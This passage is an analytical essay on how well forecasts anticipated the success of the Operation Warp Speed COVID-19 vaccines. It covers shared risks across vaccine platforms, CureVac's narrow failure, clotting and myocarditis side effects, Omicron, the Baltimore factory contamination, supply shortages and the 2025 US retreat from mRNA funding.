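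The programme met its revised goal of 300 million doses by mid-2021, even though it had only two successes on the strictest definition and its plan implied three. Americans had received more than 300 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines by the end of June, because the government ordered more of both once it knew they worked.

### How the forecasts compare

The CGD model predicted an average of 1.43 approvals among the six by September 2023, with a 16.6% chance of three or more. McDonnell and colleagues did not count emergency authorisations, such as the FDA's in December 2020, but they did count conditional approvals, in which a regulator licenses a vaccine for general use while requiring further studies. The EU gave this kind of approval to Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, and to Moderna's, AstraZeneca's, Johnson & Johnson's and Novavax's by the end of 2021. At least five of the six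 therefore count as approved.

McDonnell and colleagues do not give a probability for five or more approvals, but their other figures imply that it is at most about 2%. The average number of approvals equals the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to six. The first three of these chances add up to 1.387, which leaves only about 0.043 for the other three. Five or more approvals can't be more likely than four or more, so the chance of five or more is at most half of 0.043.

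The model's timeline was also too slow. It estimated a 1.7% chance that a stringent regulator would approve any vaccine in 2020, but the EU approved one ten days before the end of the year.

The nested model seems to do just as badly at first. If all six vaccines are treated as being in phase 3, it expects about 1.6 successes and gives six out of six a 0.3% chance:

| Number of successes | CGD model | Nested model |
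|---|---|---|
| At least one | 78.6% | 74% |
| At least two | 43.5% | 49% |
| At least three | 16.6% | 24% |
| At least five | About 2% or less | 2% |
| All six | Not published | 0.3% |

But in the nested model, a vaccine succeeds only if it also reaches substantial production quickly, so the last column of the scoring table is the closest match. Two vaccines met that standard in the United States, and the chance of two or more successes under the model was 49%. If AstraZeneca's vaccine also counts because of its large production elsewhere, there were three successes, which had a 24% chance, so neither result is surprising.

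Treating all six vaccines as in phase 3 makes the model look a little better than it should, since only three had reached that stage by late August 2020. With the vaccines at their actual stages, the expected number of successes falls to about 1.1, and the chance of two or more falls to 31%. The model was somewhat pessimistic on this basis, but a single result to which it gave a 31% chance is weak evidence against it.

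Forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccines would protect people. Eleven of the experts interviewed for the CGD model predicted the efficacy of the first vaccines. Their average answer was 61%, and the most hopeful said 75% to 80%. The average was close for AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson but far too low for the other three successful vaccines. The comparison is loose because the experts were asked about preventing infection, while the trials mostly counted illness. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, which combined predictions from experts and trained forecasters, also found that they had underestimated efficacy, though their combined forecast of when the FDA would approve a vaccine was accurate.

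This error may help explain the low odds of approval. An expert who expects efficacy of about 61%, when the minimum is 50%, will think many vaccines are likely to fall just short. If the expected figure is 90%, a vaccine can do much worse than expected and still pass.

### What one round of trials can show

Ahuja and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the run of successes: luck, better odds than they had assumed, or more correlation. The CGD model's inputs show why it is hard to choose among them.

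With the CGD model's standard inputs, an mRNA vaccine that reaches phase 3 has a 47% chance of passing it and then a 74% chance of approval, or 35% overall. The overall chances for vector and protein vaccines are 37% and 48%, so the average for the six vaccines is 40%. If all six had reached phase 3 and their results were independent, the chance of five or more succeeding would be about 4%, which is unlikely but could happen by luck.

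With the CGD model's optimistic inputs, the average chance of success rises to 65%, and the chance of five or more successes rises to 31%. The actual outcome is about eight times as likely under these inputs as under the standard ones. That is fairly good evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, provided each vaccine's success was independent of the others'.

Suppose the experts were right about the average of 40%, but the vaccines shared much more of their risk. There is a 40% chance that the virus is an easy target, in which case each vaccine has an 85% chance of success. Otherwise, each has only a 10% chance. The average is still 40%, since 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40. But the chance of five or more successes is 31%, the same as with the optimistic inputs.

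These two explanations fit the outcome equally well, but they imply very different risks of all six vaccines failing. If the vaccines succeed or fail independently, the risk is about 0.2% under optimistic inputs. If success depends mostly on whether the virus is an easy target, the risk is about 32%. A government that believed the first explanation could safely back fewer vaccines next time. If the second is true, backing more vaccines of the same kinds would do little to reduce the risk, and the government would also need a plan for having no vaccine.

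## Did vaccines built on the same platform succeed and fail together?

OWS backed only two vaccines on each platform, too few to show how closely their results were linked. In the larger worldwide record, vaccines on the same platform often had similar efficacy and shared side effects. There is much less evidence on whether they fail together, because so few vaccines failed in large trials.

### The third mRNA vaccine

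CureVac, a German company, was the third developer to bring an mRNA vaccine to phase 3. Like Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, its candidate, CVnCoV, carried instructions for the full-length spike protein, held in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. The fat droplet enclosing its mRNA was nearly identical to Pfizer's.

*Efficacy and safety of the CVnCoV SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine candidate* (Kremsner, Ahuad Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of HERALD, the vaccine's main trial. The trial enrolled 39,680 adults in ten countries in Europe and Latin America between December 2020 and April 2021. In the main analysis, 83 people fell ill with COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 145 in a placebo group of similar size. Efficacy was 48.2%, about half that of the other two mRNA vaccines.

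The vaccine failed only narrowly. Its efficacy was 47% in an interim analysis in June 2021, which did not meet the trial's success criteria, according to Clinical Trials Arena. In the final analysis, efficacy was less than two percentage points below the FDA's 50% minimum, and the lower end of the confidence interval (31.0% to 61.4%) was just above the 30% that the trial required. Efficacy against moderate and severe illness was 70.7%, slightly above the 66.1% that Johnson & Johnson reported for a similar outcome, though the definitions differ.

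CureVac withdrew its application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in October 2021, The Pharma Letter reported. Kremsner and colleagues cite new variants and the time further development would take as reasons. Europe also had better vaccines by then. If CureVac's had been the only one available, regulators might well have cleared it.

### Variants, dose or chemistry

CureVac's executives blamed variants. By June, scientists had sequenced the virus from 124 of the trial's cases, and only one was the original strain, according to Scientific American's *CureVac COVID Vaccine Letdown Spotlights mRNA Design Challenges*. *Shooting at a Moving Target* gives a later count of 204 cases, 51% of them caused by variants the World Health Organization had classed as "of concern" and another 21% by Lambda, a variant first found in Peru.

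Pfizer's vaccine worked well against variants, which counts against this explanation. British researchers found it 92% effective against Alpha and 83% against Delta, and a study in Qatar found it about 75% effective against Beta. Kathleen Neuzil, a vaccine researcher at the University of Maryland, found it hard to believe that variants could have such a large effect, according to New Atlas' *Once-promising mRNA COVID-19 vaccine disappoints with final trial data*.

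Peter Kremsner, who led the trial, thought the dose was "the culprit". Each injection contained 12 micrograms of mRNA, compared with 30 for Pfizer's and 100 for Moderna's. CureVac's first human trial, described in *Safety and immunogenicity of an mRNA-lipid nanoparticle vaccine candidate against SARS-CoV-2*, had found that antibodies rose with the dose, but so did side effects. At 12 micrograms, 19 of 23 volunteers developed neutralising antibodies. The levels were similar to those in people who had recovered from COVID-19, but well below those from the other mRNA vaccines.

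Other researchers suspected that volunteers couldn't tolerate a higher dose of CureVac's vaccine because of its chemistry. Human cells treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection and respond with inflammation. Pfizer and Moderna reduced this response by replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a modified form. CureVac kept natural uridine and tried to avoid the response by changing the RNA sequence instead. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* explains that developers kept doses of unmodified mRNA low because they expected it to provoke more inflammation.

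*Relating in vitro neutralisation level and protection in the CVnCoV (CUREVAC) trial* (Cromer, Reynaldi and colleagues, 2022) found that dose and variants together explain the vaccine's low efficacy, and that its antibody levels predicted this result. This also answers Neuzil's objection. A vaccine that produces very high antibody levels can still protect most people even when those antibodies are much less effective against a variant. CureVac's vaccine produced lower levels, so a similar drop in effectiveness left fewer people protected.

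The dose alone probably doesn't explain the result. An analysis of seven other vaccine trials, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, found that antibodies at about 20% of the average level in recovered patients gave 50% protection. CureVac's vaccine produced antibodies at roughly that average level, so it should have been more than 48% effective against the original virus.

The evidence on whether modifying the mRNA matters is mixed. CureVac's second version, CV2CoV, kept the first version's unmodified mRNA, spike and droplet, and changed only the stretches of RNA on either side of the spike's code (*Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*). Harvard Medical School reported that it produced ten times as many antibodies in monkeys as the first version, so unmodified mRNA still had promise. But when CureVac and GSK later tested modified and unmodified mRNA in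 people, they took the modified version forward, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *CureVac* (2023).

### Drawing the line between subcategories

Ahuja and colleagues would have put the Pfizer, Moderna and CureVac vaccines in one subcategory, mRNA in fat droplets. In their model, the success of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines means that CureVac's also clears the overall, platform and subcategory hurdles. Its chance of success then rises from 22% to 50%, the chance that a phase 3 candidate clears its own hurdle.

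If unmodified mRNA had been a separate subcategory, that hurdle would have remained uncertain, and CureVac's chance would have been 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This seems the better forecast, but the subcategory is easy to choose in hindsight. The vaccines also differed in dose, storage temperature and the regions around the spike's code, and any of these differences could have defined a subcategory. A planner did have some reason to choose chemistry, because Drew Weissman, who helped discover the value of modified uridine in the mid-2000s, had long argued that it was essential.

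The platform's record could mislead people. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* gave CureVac's vaccine a high score of 4.4, partly because regulators had already approved two vaccines based on "the same principle". The antibody levels in CureVac's early trial were a better warning. Across the seven trials, the correlation between antibody level and efficacy was 0.905, and *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging* later found that several studies agreed on the relationship. Planners in 2020 didn't have this evidence. That October, McDonnell and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew which immune responses predicted protection.

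### Adenoviral vectors and rare blood clots

Four vaccines with non-replicating adenoviral vectors came into wide use. AstraZeneca's uses a chimpanzee adenovirus, and Johnson & Johnson's uses a human one, type 26. The single-dose vaccine from the Chinese company CanSino uses human type 5. Sputnik V, from Russia's Gamaleya Institute, uses type 26 for the first dose and type 5 for the second, so that immunity to the first vector doesn't weaken the second dose.

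All four vaccines had efficacies above 50%. AstraZeneca's was 67%, Johnson & Johnson's 66% and CanSino's 57%. Gamaleya reported 91.6% for Sputnik V, based on 16 cases among about 15,000 vaccinated people and 62 among about 4,900 who received a placebo. Outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the published data, and neither the EMA nor the World Health Organization approved the vaccine. If Gamaleya's figure is right, the choice of carriers and the number of doses matter considerably within this platform. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had a higher efficacy, about 79%, in a separate trial that gave two doses instead of one, which also suggests that the number of doses matters.

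The clearest shared failure among the vector vaccines was a clotting side effect. In early 2021, doctors in Europe began to see unusual clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's vaccine. The patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. American doctors then found the same syndrome after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

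In both cases, patients had antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. These antibodies activate platelets, which causes clots and uses up the platelets. A leading explanation for the link to both vaccines is that the protein sticks to the adenovirus's shell, and in rare cases the immune system then attacks the protein. If so, the adenovirus carrier causes the reaction rather than the spike protein.

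British authorities counted about 15 cases per million first doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, with a higher rate in younger adults. By March 2022, the FDA had counted 60 cases and nine deaths after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, or just over three cases per million doses. Differences in age and reporting may explain part of the gap.

No phase 3 trial could have detected this reliably. AstraZeneca's US-led trial vaccinated about 21,600 people. At 15 cases per million, the expected number of cases was 0.3, and the chance of seeing even one was about 28%.

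Regulators responded differently to the same risk. The EMA judged that the benefits of both vaccines outweighed it. Britain offered people under 30, and then under 40, an alternative to AstraZeneca's vaccine. Denmark removed both vaccines from its programme. The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days in April 2021, recommended mRNA vaccines over it that December, and in May 2022 limited it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another vaccine. The availability of mRNA vaccines made these restrictions easier to accept.

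Merck's two replicating-vector vaccines failed earlier, because they produced weak immune responses. Neither used an adenovirus, so they don't directly test the experts' ratings for adenoviral vectors. Both failures suggest a weakness in replicating vectors, but the vaccines also shared a developer, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of the platform from that of the developer.

### Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines

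The mRNA vaccines, Pfizer's and Moderna's, also shared a side effect. Both can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in teenage boys and young men within days of the second dose. In the first months of use in the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17. Among men aged 18 to 24, the rate was 50 to 60 per million for both vaccines.

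Those rates are several times higher than the rates of clotting after vector vaccines, but the myocarditis was fatal much less often, and most patients recovered quickly. Regulators added warnings in mid-2021 and kept both vaccines in use. Some Nordic countries stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to younger people, or to younger men, and offered them Pfizer's instead. So a flaw shared by a platform's vaccines doesn't always force all of them out of use, and a second vaccine on the same platform can still be useful when the risk differs between them.

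Oh and colleagues note that COVID-19 causes both clots and myocarditis far more often than the vaccines do. That comparison is less helpful for young men, who had the highest risk of myocarditis from vaccination and a low risk of severe COVID-19.

### Inactivated, protein and DNA vaccines

Most vaccines on the other platforms also worked. *Effect of Platform Type on Clinical Efficacy of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines* (Goryaynov and Gurova, 2024) covers 35 randomised trials of 16 vaccines. The table shows the results in fully vaccinated people for vaccines that OWS did not back, except CureVac's and CanSino's.

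| Platform | Vaccine | Cases, vaccine and control | Efficacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivated | Sinopharm, Wuhan | 26 and 95 | 73% (58–82) |
| Inactivated | Sinopharm, Beijing | 21 and 95 | 78% (65–86) |
| Inactivated | Sinovac, trial in Brazil | 67 and 133 | 50% (34–63) |
| Inactivated | Sinovac, trial in Turkey | 9 and 32 | 83% (65–92) |
| Inactivated | Bharat Biotech | 24 and 106 | 78% (65–86) |
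| Protein subunit | Zhifei | 158 and 580 | 76% (71–80) |
| Protein subunit | Clover | 52 and 155 | 67% (54–77) |
| Virus-like particle | Medicago | 32 and 114 | 76% (64–84) |
| DNA | Zydus | 20 and 61 | 67% (48–81) |

Sinovac's two results differ by 33 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the vaccines in the table. The Brazilian trial recruited health workers, who were heavily exposed to the virus, and the two trials defined and checked cases differently. A forecaster who saw only one trial could easily have misjudged the vaccine, let alone inactivated vaccines in general. The two Sinopharm results are not independent, because both vaccines were compared with the same placebo group.

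The protein vaccines mostly did well, including Novavax's. Sanofi's dosing error came from its own measurements, and the University of Queensland dropped its vaccine because it interfered with HIV tests. Neither problem was a reason to expect other protein vaccines to fail.

DNA vaccines had the weakest record. India authorised Zydus's vaccine in August 2021, but the Japanese company AnGes abandoned its candidate in 2022 after disappointing results. Zydus's success shows that the platform could work, although its vaccine saw little use.

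The boundaries between platforms are partly a matter of choice. Medicago's vaccine, for example, consists of spike proteins on an empty shell that resembles a virus. McDonnell and colleagues counted it as a protein-subunit vaccine, while Goryaynov and Gurova classified it as a platform of its own.

### Why dropouts are hard to count

Most candidates never reached an efficacy trial. *Status Report on COVID-19 Vaccines Development* lists seven RNA vaccines, six DNA vaccines and about 15 viral-vector vaccines in human trials on 4 February 2021. By August 2023, Goryaynov and Gurova had found suitable efficacy trials for three RNA vaccines, one DNA vaccine and three viral-vector vaccines. Their review did not include the trials of some vaccines, such as Sputnik V, so these counts do not give success rates.

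They also don't show why the others stopped. Imperial College London decided in January 2021 not to take its RNA vaccine into a large trial, because other vaccines were already reaching the public. The vaccine's early results were also weak, so it might have failed anyway. Sanofi dropped an mRNA vaccine in September 2021 because it saw enough mRNA vaccine on the market, even though nearly all volunteers had developed antibodies. Medicago's owner closed the company a year after Canada approved its vaccine. Valneva won EU approval for an inactivated vaccine in 2022 but stopped making it because orders were too small.

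Counting these cases as failures gives a misleading picture of shared risk. Pfizer's success was evidence that Sanofi's mRNA vaccine could work, but it also made Sanofi less likely to ever sell it. The shared technology makes outcomes on a platform more alike, while competition makes them less alike. Someone insuring against technical failure cares only about the shared technology, because Sanofi would have had a market if Pfizer's vaccine had failed.

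### How much the platform explains

Goryaynov and Gurova used meta-regression, which compares results across trials, to test whether a vaccine's platform predicts its efficacy. They adjusted for the number of doses, the participants' average age and the share of the control group that fell ill, a rough stand-in for the variant in circulation.

After these adjustments, people who received mRNA vaccines fell ill 70% less often than those who received vector vaccines, and people who received protein vaccines fell ill 37% less often. Inactivated vaccines did about as well as vector vaccines. People who received the one DNA vaccine fell ill about two and a half times as often as those who received vector vaccines.

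The 70% for mRNA describes only Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, not mRNA vaccines in general. CureVac's trial fitted the model so badly that Goryaynov and Gurova gave it its own adjustment, which effectively removed it from the comparison. The rate of illness among its vaccinated participants was about seven times what the model would otherwise have implied. With the adjustment, the share of the variation between trials that the model explained rose from 42% to 96%.

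The number of trials also overstates the evidence. Ten of the 11 mRNA trials tested Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine, several of them in children. These trials give a precise estimate for those two vaccines but provide little evidence about how well a fourth mRNA vaccine would work. The ranking of the other platforms is even less certain. Oh and colleagues also rank mRNA first, but they name inactivated vaccines as the least effective in one part of their paper and protein vaccines in another.

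Even a reliable ranking would not show that failures cluster by platform. The platform seems to have affected efficacy, which was about 95% for the two successful mRNA vaccines and around 65% for most vector vaccines. Both figures are above the 50% minimum, so the difference caused no failures. If the minimum had been 70%, AstraZeneca's, Johnson & Johnson's and CanSino's vaccines would all have failed, and people would now say that vector vaccines failed together.

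The review also provides little evidence about early failures. Goryaynov and Gurova found few small trials with poor results, and suggest that developers had already dropped the weak candidates. Of the 16 vaccines they covered, 14 had an efficacy of at least 50% in at least one trial in adults. The exceptions were CureVac's vaccine and Sanofi's two-strain vaccine, which use different platforms.

### Were the experts right about correlation?

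The experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed in 2020 expected results to be closely linked among adenoviral vector vaccines and only loosely linked among mRNA vaccines. At first sight they were right, since all four vector vaccines passed but only two of the three mRNA vaccines did.

The CGD model's own formula shows how weak this evidence is. The first vector vaccine has a 50% chance of passing phase 3. With the high link, each pass raises the next vaccine's chance to 75%, so the chance of four passes is 0.5 × 0.75³, or 21%. With the low link, the later chances are only about 56%, and the chance of four passes is 9%. The same method gives the figures for mRNA, where the first vaccine has a 47% chance:

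| Result | Chance with high link | Chance with low link |
|---|---|---|
| Four vector vaccines pass | 21% | 9% |
| Two mRNA vaccines pass, then CureVac's fails | 9% | 12% |
| Three mRNA vaccines pass | 25% | 14% |

The experts' ratings make the actual record about three times as likely as the opposite ratings would. That is modest support for the experts' ratings, and over half of it depends on CureVac's vaccine falling two percentage points short of a pass. If the vaccine had scored 50% and passed, the mRNA results would have favoured a high link, and the experts' ratings would have made the overall record only about 1.3 times as likely as the opposite ratings would.

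The vector results also have a simpler explanation, which fits them better than either column of the table. If each vaccine independently had an 85% chance of passing, all four would pass 52% of the time.

Two vaccines built on different adenoviruses caused the same rare syndrome, which supports the high rating for vectors. But Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines also shared a side effect, so the side effects don't support a low rating for mRNA.

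In the nested model, more vaccines on each platform would provide more evidence about how often individual candidates fail, but not another test of whether platforms fail. A tenth vector vaccine, for example, shares its platform hurdle with the other nine. To test platform failure further, researchers need more platforms or more pandemics.

Five of the nested model's platforms (RNA, viral vector, protein subunit, inactivated and DNA) have efficacy results from COVID-19, and each produced at least one vaccine that protected people. With the probabilities that Ahuja and colleagues chose in August 2020, and assuming no problem common to all vaccines, the chance that all five platforms would be sound was 12%. Ahuja and colleagues were probably too pessimistic about RNA and DNA. But if every platform had a 20% chance of a fatal problem, all five would be sound 33% of the time, so the five successes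 don't rule out a risk of that size.

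## Which shared causes of failure did the platform models leave out?

The nested model and the CGD model both group vaccines mainly by technology. But the six OWS vaccines also shared a target and competed for some of the same supplies, and two were made at the same factory in Baltimore. Between 2021 and 2025, mutations in the target, contamination at the factory, a supply shortage and a change in government policy each affected several vaccines at once.

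### One target for six vaccines

All six OWS vaccines target the spike protein, an approach that GAO says all COVID-19 vaccines share. The spike was a good choice because antibodies that stick to it can block infection, and earlier research on SARS and MERS, two diseases caused by related viruses, had pointed to the same protein.

Five of the six also shared one alteration to the spike. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. Before the pandemic, researchers working on MERS had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a stiffer one, held it in that shape. Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi all made this change, while AstraZeneca used the natural spike. If the change had made the spike a worse target, one mistake would have weakened five vaccines on three platforms.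 In fact, the vaccines with the highest efficacy used it.

The code from Ahuja and colleagues gives the spike a 100% chance of working by default. If that chance were 90%, the chance that at least one of the six phase 3 vaccines discussed earlier succeeds would fall from 74% to 67%.

This also changes which vaccine a government should buy next. A seventh vaccine, in phase 1 and on a fourth established platform, would add 2.1 percentage points if it targeted the spike. It would add 3.0 points if it had a different target that was just as likely to work, even though its own odds of success would be the same. But the advantage disappears if the other target's chance of working is below about 61%. In 2020, no other target had nearly as much evidence behind it as the spike, so backing six spike vaccines was probably right, even though it left the portfolio less diverse than its three platforms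 suggested.

### Omicron

Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, almost a year after the US authorised its first COVID-19 vaccines. Its spike had more than 30 mutations, many of them in the part that attaches to human cells, where the most effective antibodies bind.

Andrews, Stowe and colleagues (2022), in *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant*, measured the effect in England. They took people with symptoms and compared vaccination rates between those who tested positive and those who tested negative. The table shows their estimates of how far two doses reduced the risk of symptomatic illness:

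| Vaccine | Delta, 25 weeks or more after the second dose | Omicron, 2 to 4 weeks after | Omicron, 25 weeks or more after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 63% | 66% | 9% |
| Moderna | 80% | 75% | 15% |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | 44% | 49% | None |

Among people who had their second dose at least 25 weeks earlier, protection from each of the three vaccines was at least 44 percentage points lower against Omicron than against Delta, the variant before it. A third dose, of Pfizer's vaccine, raised protection against Omicron to 62–67%, but ten weeks later it had fallen to 40–46%.

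*Neutralization of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Omicron Variant by Sera From BNT162b2 or CoronaVac Vaccine Recipients* (Lu, Mok and colleagues, 2022) reports laboratory tests of blood from vaccinated people. None of the 25 samples from people who had received two doses of Sinovac's inactivated vaccine had detectable antibodies that could neutralise Omicron, even though inactivated vaccines contain the whole virus and might be expected to cope better with a changed spike. Only five or six of the 25 samples from people given Pfizer's vaccine had such antibodies.

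Protection against severe illness held up much better. In Hong Kong's Omicron wave, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine reduced the risk of severe illness or death by 89% among people aged 60 or over, and two doses of Sinovac's reduced it by 70% (*Vaccine effectiveness of one, two, and three doses of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac against COVID-19 in Hong Kong*, McMenamin, Nealon and colleagues, 2022). Omicron was therefore a shared failure only if the aim was to stop infections rather than prevent deaths.

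The nested model's "overall" condition does not cover an event like this. It covers only whether a vaccine is feasible, which the simulation determines once, before the first delivery. A vaccine that passes counts as a success and keeps its full value from then on.

That was reasonable for the decision the economists were modelling. They wanted to know what a government would gain by starting vaccination three or six months sooner, and Omicron arrived well after that period. But Omicron undermines another of their assumptions, that all harm stops once 70% of people are vaccinated. Several countries that had passed 70% recorded their highest ever case counts in early 2022.

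A model could treat a change in the virus as a risk that grows with time. The platform would then matter again after the shared failure, because some developers can change their vaccine's target faster than others. The FDA authorised Omicron-adapted boosters from Pfizer and Moderna in August 2022, but did not authorise Novavax's first updated vaccine until October 2023. Funding several platforms could not prevent the loss of protection, but it made the United States more likely to have a vaccine that developers could update quickly.

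### One factory for two vaccines

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson relied on Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, to make their vaccines' main ingredient in Baltimore. In June 2020, the US government agreed to pay Emergent about $628 million, mostly to reserve factory space for COVID-19 vaccines. GAO listed the company as a manufacturing partner in February 2021, shortly before the problems there became public.

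Each of the two vaccines is a live carrier virus that workers grow in tanks of human cells. If one carrier gets into a tank meant for the other, it can infect the cells and spoil the batch. In early 2021, AstraZeneca's virus got into a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Johnson & Johnson's quality checks caught it, and press reports at the end of March said up to 15 million doses were lost. The government then put Johnson & Johnson in charge of vaccine production at the plant and told Emergent to stop making AstraZeneca's vaccine there.

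In April, FDA inspectors found that Emergent had not thoroughly investigated the contamination and that its staff had moved between production areas with no record of showering or changing gowns. They also reported peeling paint, damaged floors, poor training and a building unsuited to its purpose. Emergent stopped production at the FDA's request. In June, the FDA released enough of the plant's Johnson & Johnson vaccine for about 10 million doses and rejected other batches, which press reports put at about 60 million doses. Production resumed in late July.

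The total loss was much larger. In May 2022, two U.S. House committees reported that quality failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of material for nearly 400 million doses. The government had ordered about that many doses of the two vaccines combined. The committees also accused Emergent of hiding signs of quality problems from inspectors. The company said it had been open with the FDA and Congress.

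In the nested model, a manufacturing failure like this is a problem with the individual candidate. Ahuja and colleagues cite Johnson & Johnson's trouble as an example of how a production process can go wrong. But the model assumes that problems at the candidate level are independent of each other, which isn't true when candidates share a plant.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a problem at the shared plant causes both vaccines to fail. We can raise the chance of success specific to each vaccine from 0.5 to 0.625 so that its overall chance stays the same. The chance that at least one of the two works then falls from 43% to 40%. The drop is small because the model already links the two vaccines through their platform and subcategory.

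In this case, a vaccine's platform partly indicated where it was made. Both vaccines were made in Baltimore because the plant there could grow carrier viruses, while Pfizer and Moderna made theirs elsewhere with different equipment. A government that had diversified by platform therefore also had some protection against this plant's failure, even though its models did not include factories.

In April 2021, the same two vaccines also faced an investigation into the rare clotting syndrome, which makes the record harder to interpret. A planner who saw only that two vector vaccines were in trouble at once might wrongly blame the technology for both problems. The contamination at the plant would have needed fixing whatever carrier virus the vaccines used, and moving production elsewhere would not have stopped the clots.

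### Bags, filters and fats

The companies also needed many of the same supplies. Staff at one facility making COVID-19 vaccines told GAO that they had trouble getting reagents, certain chemicals and disposable reactor bags, which line the tanks where manufacturers grow cells or mix ingredients. The facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to be ready to ship within a week. Glass vials and prefilled syringes were also in limited supply, and too few factories could fill vials under sterile conditions.

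Some shortages affected one platform more than others. Pfizer and Moderna needed special fats for the droplets around their mRNA, and few companies had ever made them in bulk. Shortages of bags and filters were a wider problem because makers of mRNA, vector and protein vaccines all used them. Novavax said in 2021 that such shortages were slowing its production.

Government scientists worked with all six companies to list the critical supplies their vaccines had in common. For some of these, officials used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require suppliers to fill certain orders first. According to GAO, the government had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. Officials also helped speed equipment through customs and arranged for 16 Defense Department staff to work in quality control at two plants.

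A priority order changes who gets bags first but does not itself produce more bags. Pfizer at first had less access to these orders than the companies in which the government had invested more directly, but it gained more help through its second supply deal, in December 2020. The Serum Institute of India, which made both AstraZeneca's and Novavax's vaccines, complained in early 2021 that American priority orders were holding up its bags and filters. India's own export halt that spring was a separate problem. In June, the White House removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had a vaccine authorised in the United States, so that suppliers could serve other customers sooner.

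Supplies therefore link vaccines in two opposite ways. A general shortage delays all of them, but when the total supply is fixed, a company that gets more leaves less for the others and makes their delays more likely.

The nested model only partly accounts for supply problems. Ahuja and colleagues gave better odds to platforms with established supply chains, and the 50% chance for a phase 3 candidate already accounts for possible trouble obtaining ingredients. But the model could represent a shortage that affects vaccines on several platforms only through the "overall" condition.

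Suppose that part of the risk assigned to each of the six OWS vaccines separately is really a shared 10% chance of a shortage that stops them all. To keep each vaccine's overall chance of success the same, its own chance of success has to rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The chance that at least one vaccine succeeds then falls from 74% to 69%. In 2021, shortages mostly delayed vaccines instead of stopping them, but a long enough delay has the same effect in a programme that counts a late vaccine as a failure.

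### A decision against mRNA

The US government turned against mRNA vaccines for respiratory infections after the technology had succeeded. On 5 August 2025, HHS announced it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the agency that had funded much of OWS. It said the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

HHS cancelled contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech and removed the mRNA work from several other contracts. It also turned down or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. A few projects near completion could continue, but BARDA would start no new ones. In May, HHS had already revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

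The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to "safer, broader vaccine platforms" that keep working as viruses mutate. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one example.

It had announced a programme of this kind on 1 May. Generation Gold Standard would develop flu and coronavirus vaccines from whole viruses killed with the chemical beta-propiolactone (HHS, 2025). The department said the vaccines would give long-lasting protection against many strains. It planned to begin trials of universal flu vaccines in 2026 and aimed for approval in 2029. According to HealthDay, CBS News reported that HHS had moved $500 million to the programme from other research. European Medical Journal's *US unveils new universal vaccine platform* notes that CBS also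 reported that the programme had skipped the usual scientific review at BARDA and the National Institutes of Health.

Rosen reports in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* that scientists called the officials' claims about safety and efficacy factually incorrect. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told reporters that the decision was "just wrong" and could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic (AJMC, 2025). Peter Hotez, another vaccine researcher, warned that the federal government might no longer reliably support new medical technology.

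Kennedy had a point about infection, since two doses of an mRNA vaccine gave little lasting protection against catching Omicron. But the same was true of AstraZeneca's vector vaccine. Sinovac's vaccine, which like the new programme's is made from whole virus killed with beta-propiolactone, did worse than Pfizer's in Hong Kong. The new vaccines may do better because some are nasal sprays and are meant to cover many strains, but this hasn't been shown. Scientific American's *Universal Vaccines Have Eluded Scientists for Years* points out that researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades.

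The claim about flu looks weaker still. In a trial of more than 40,000 adults aged 50 or over, Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine was 26.6% more effective than standard-dose flu vaccines (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). In June 2026, the FDA's advisers voted unanimously that its benefits outweighed its risks in this age group (Pharmacy Times, 2026). The FDA approved it on 5 August 2026, a year after the cuts. The European Commission had approved Moderna's combined COVID-19 and flu vaccine in April (CIDRAP).

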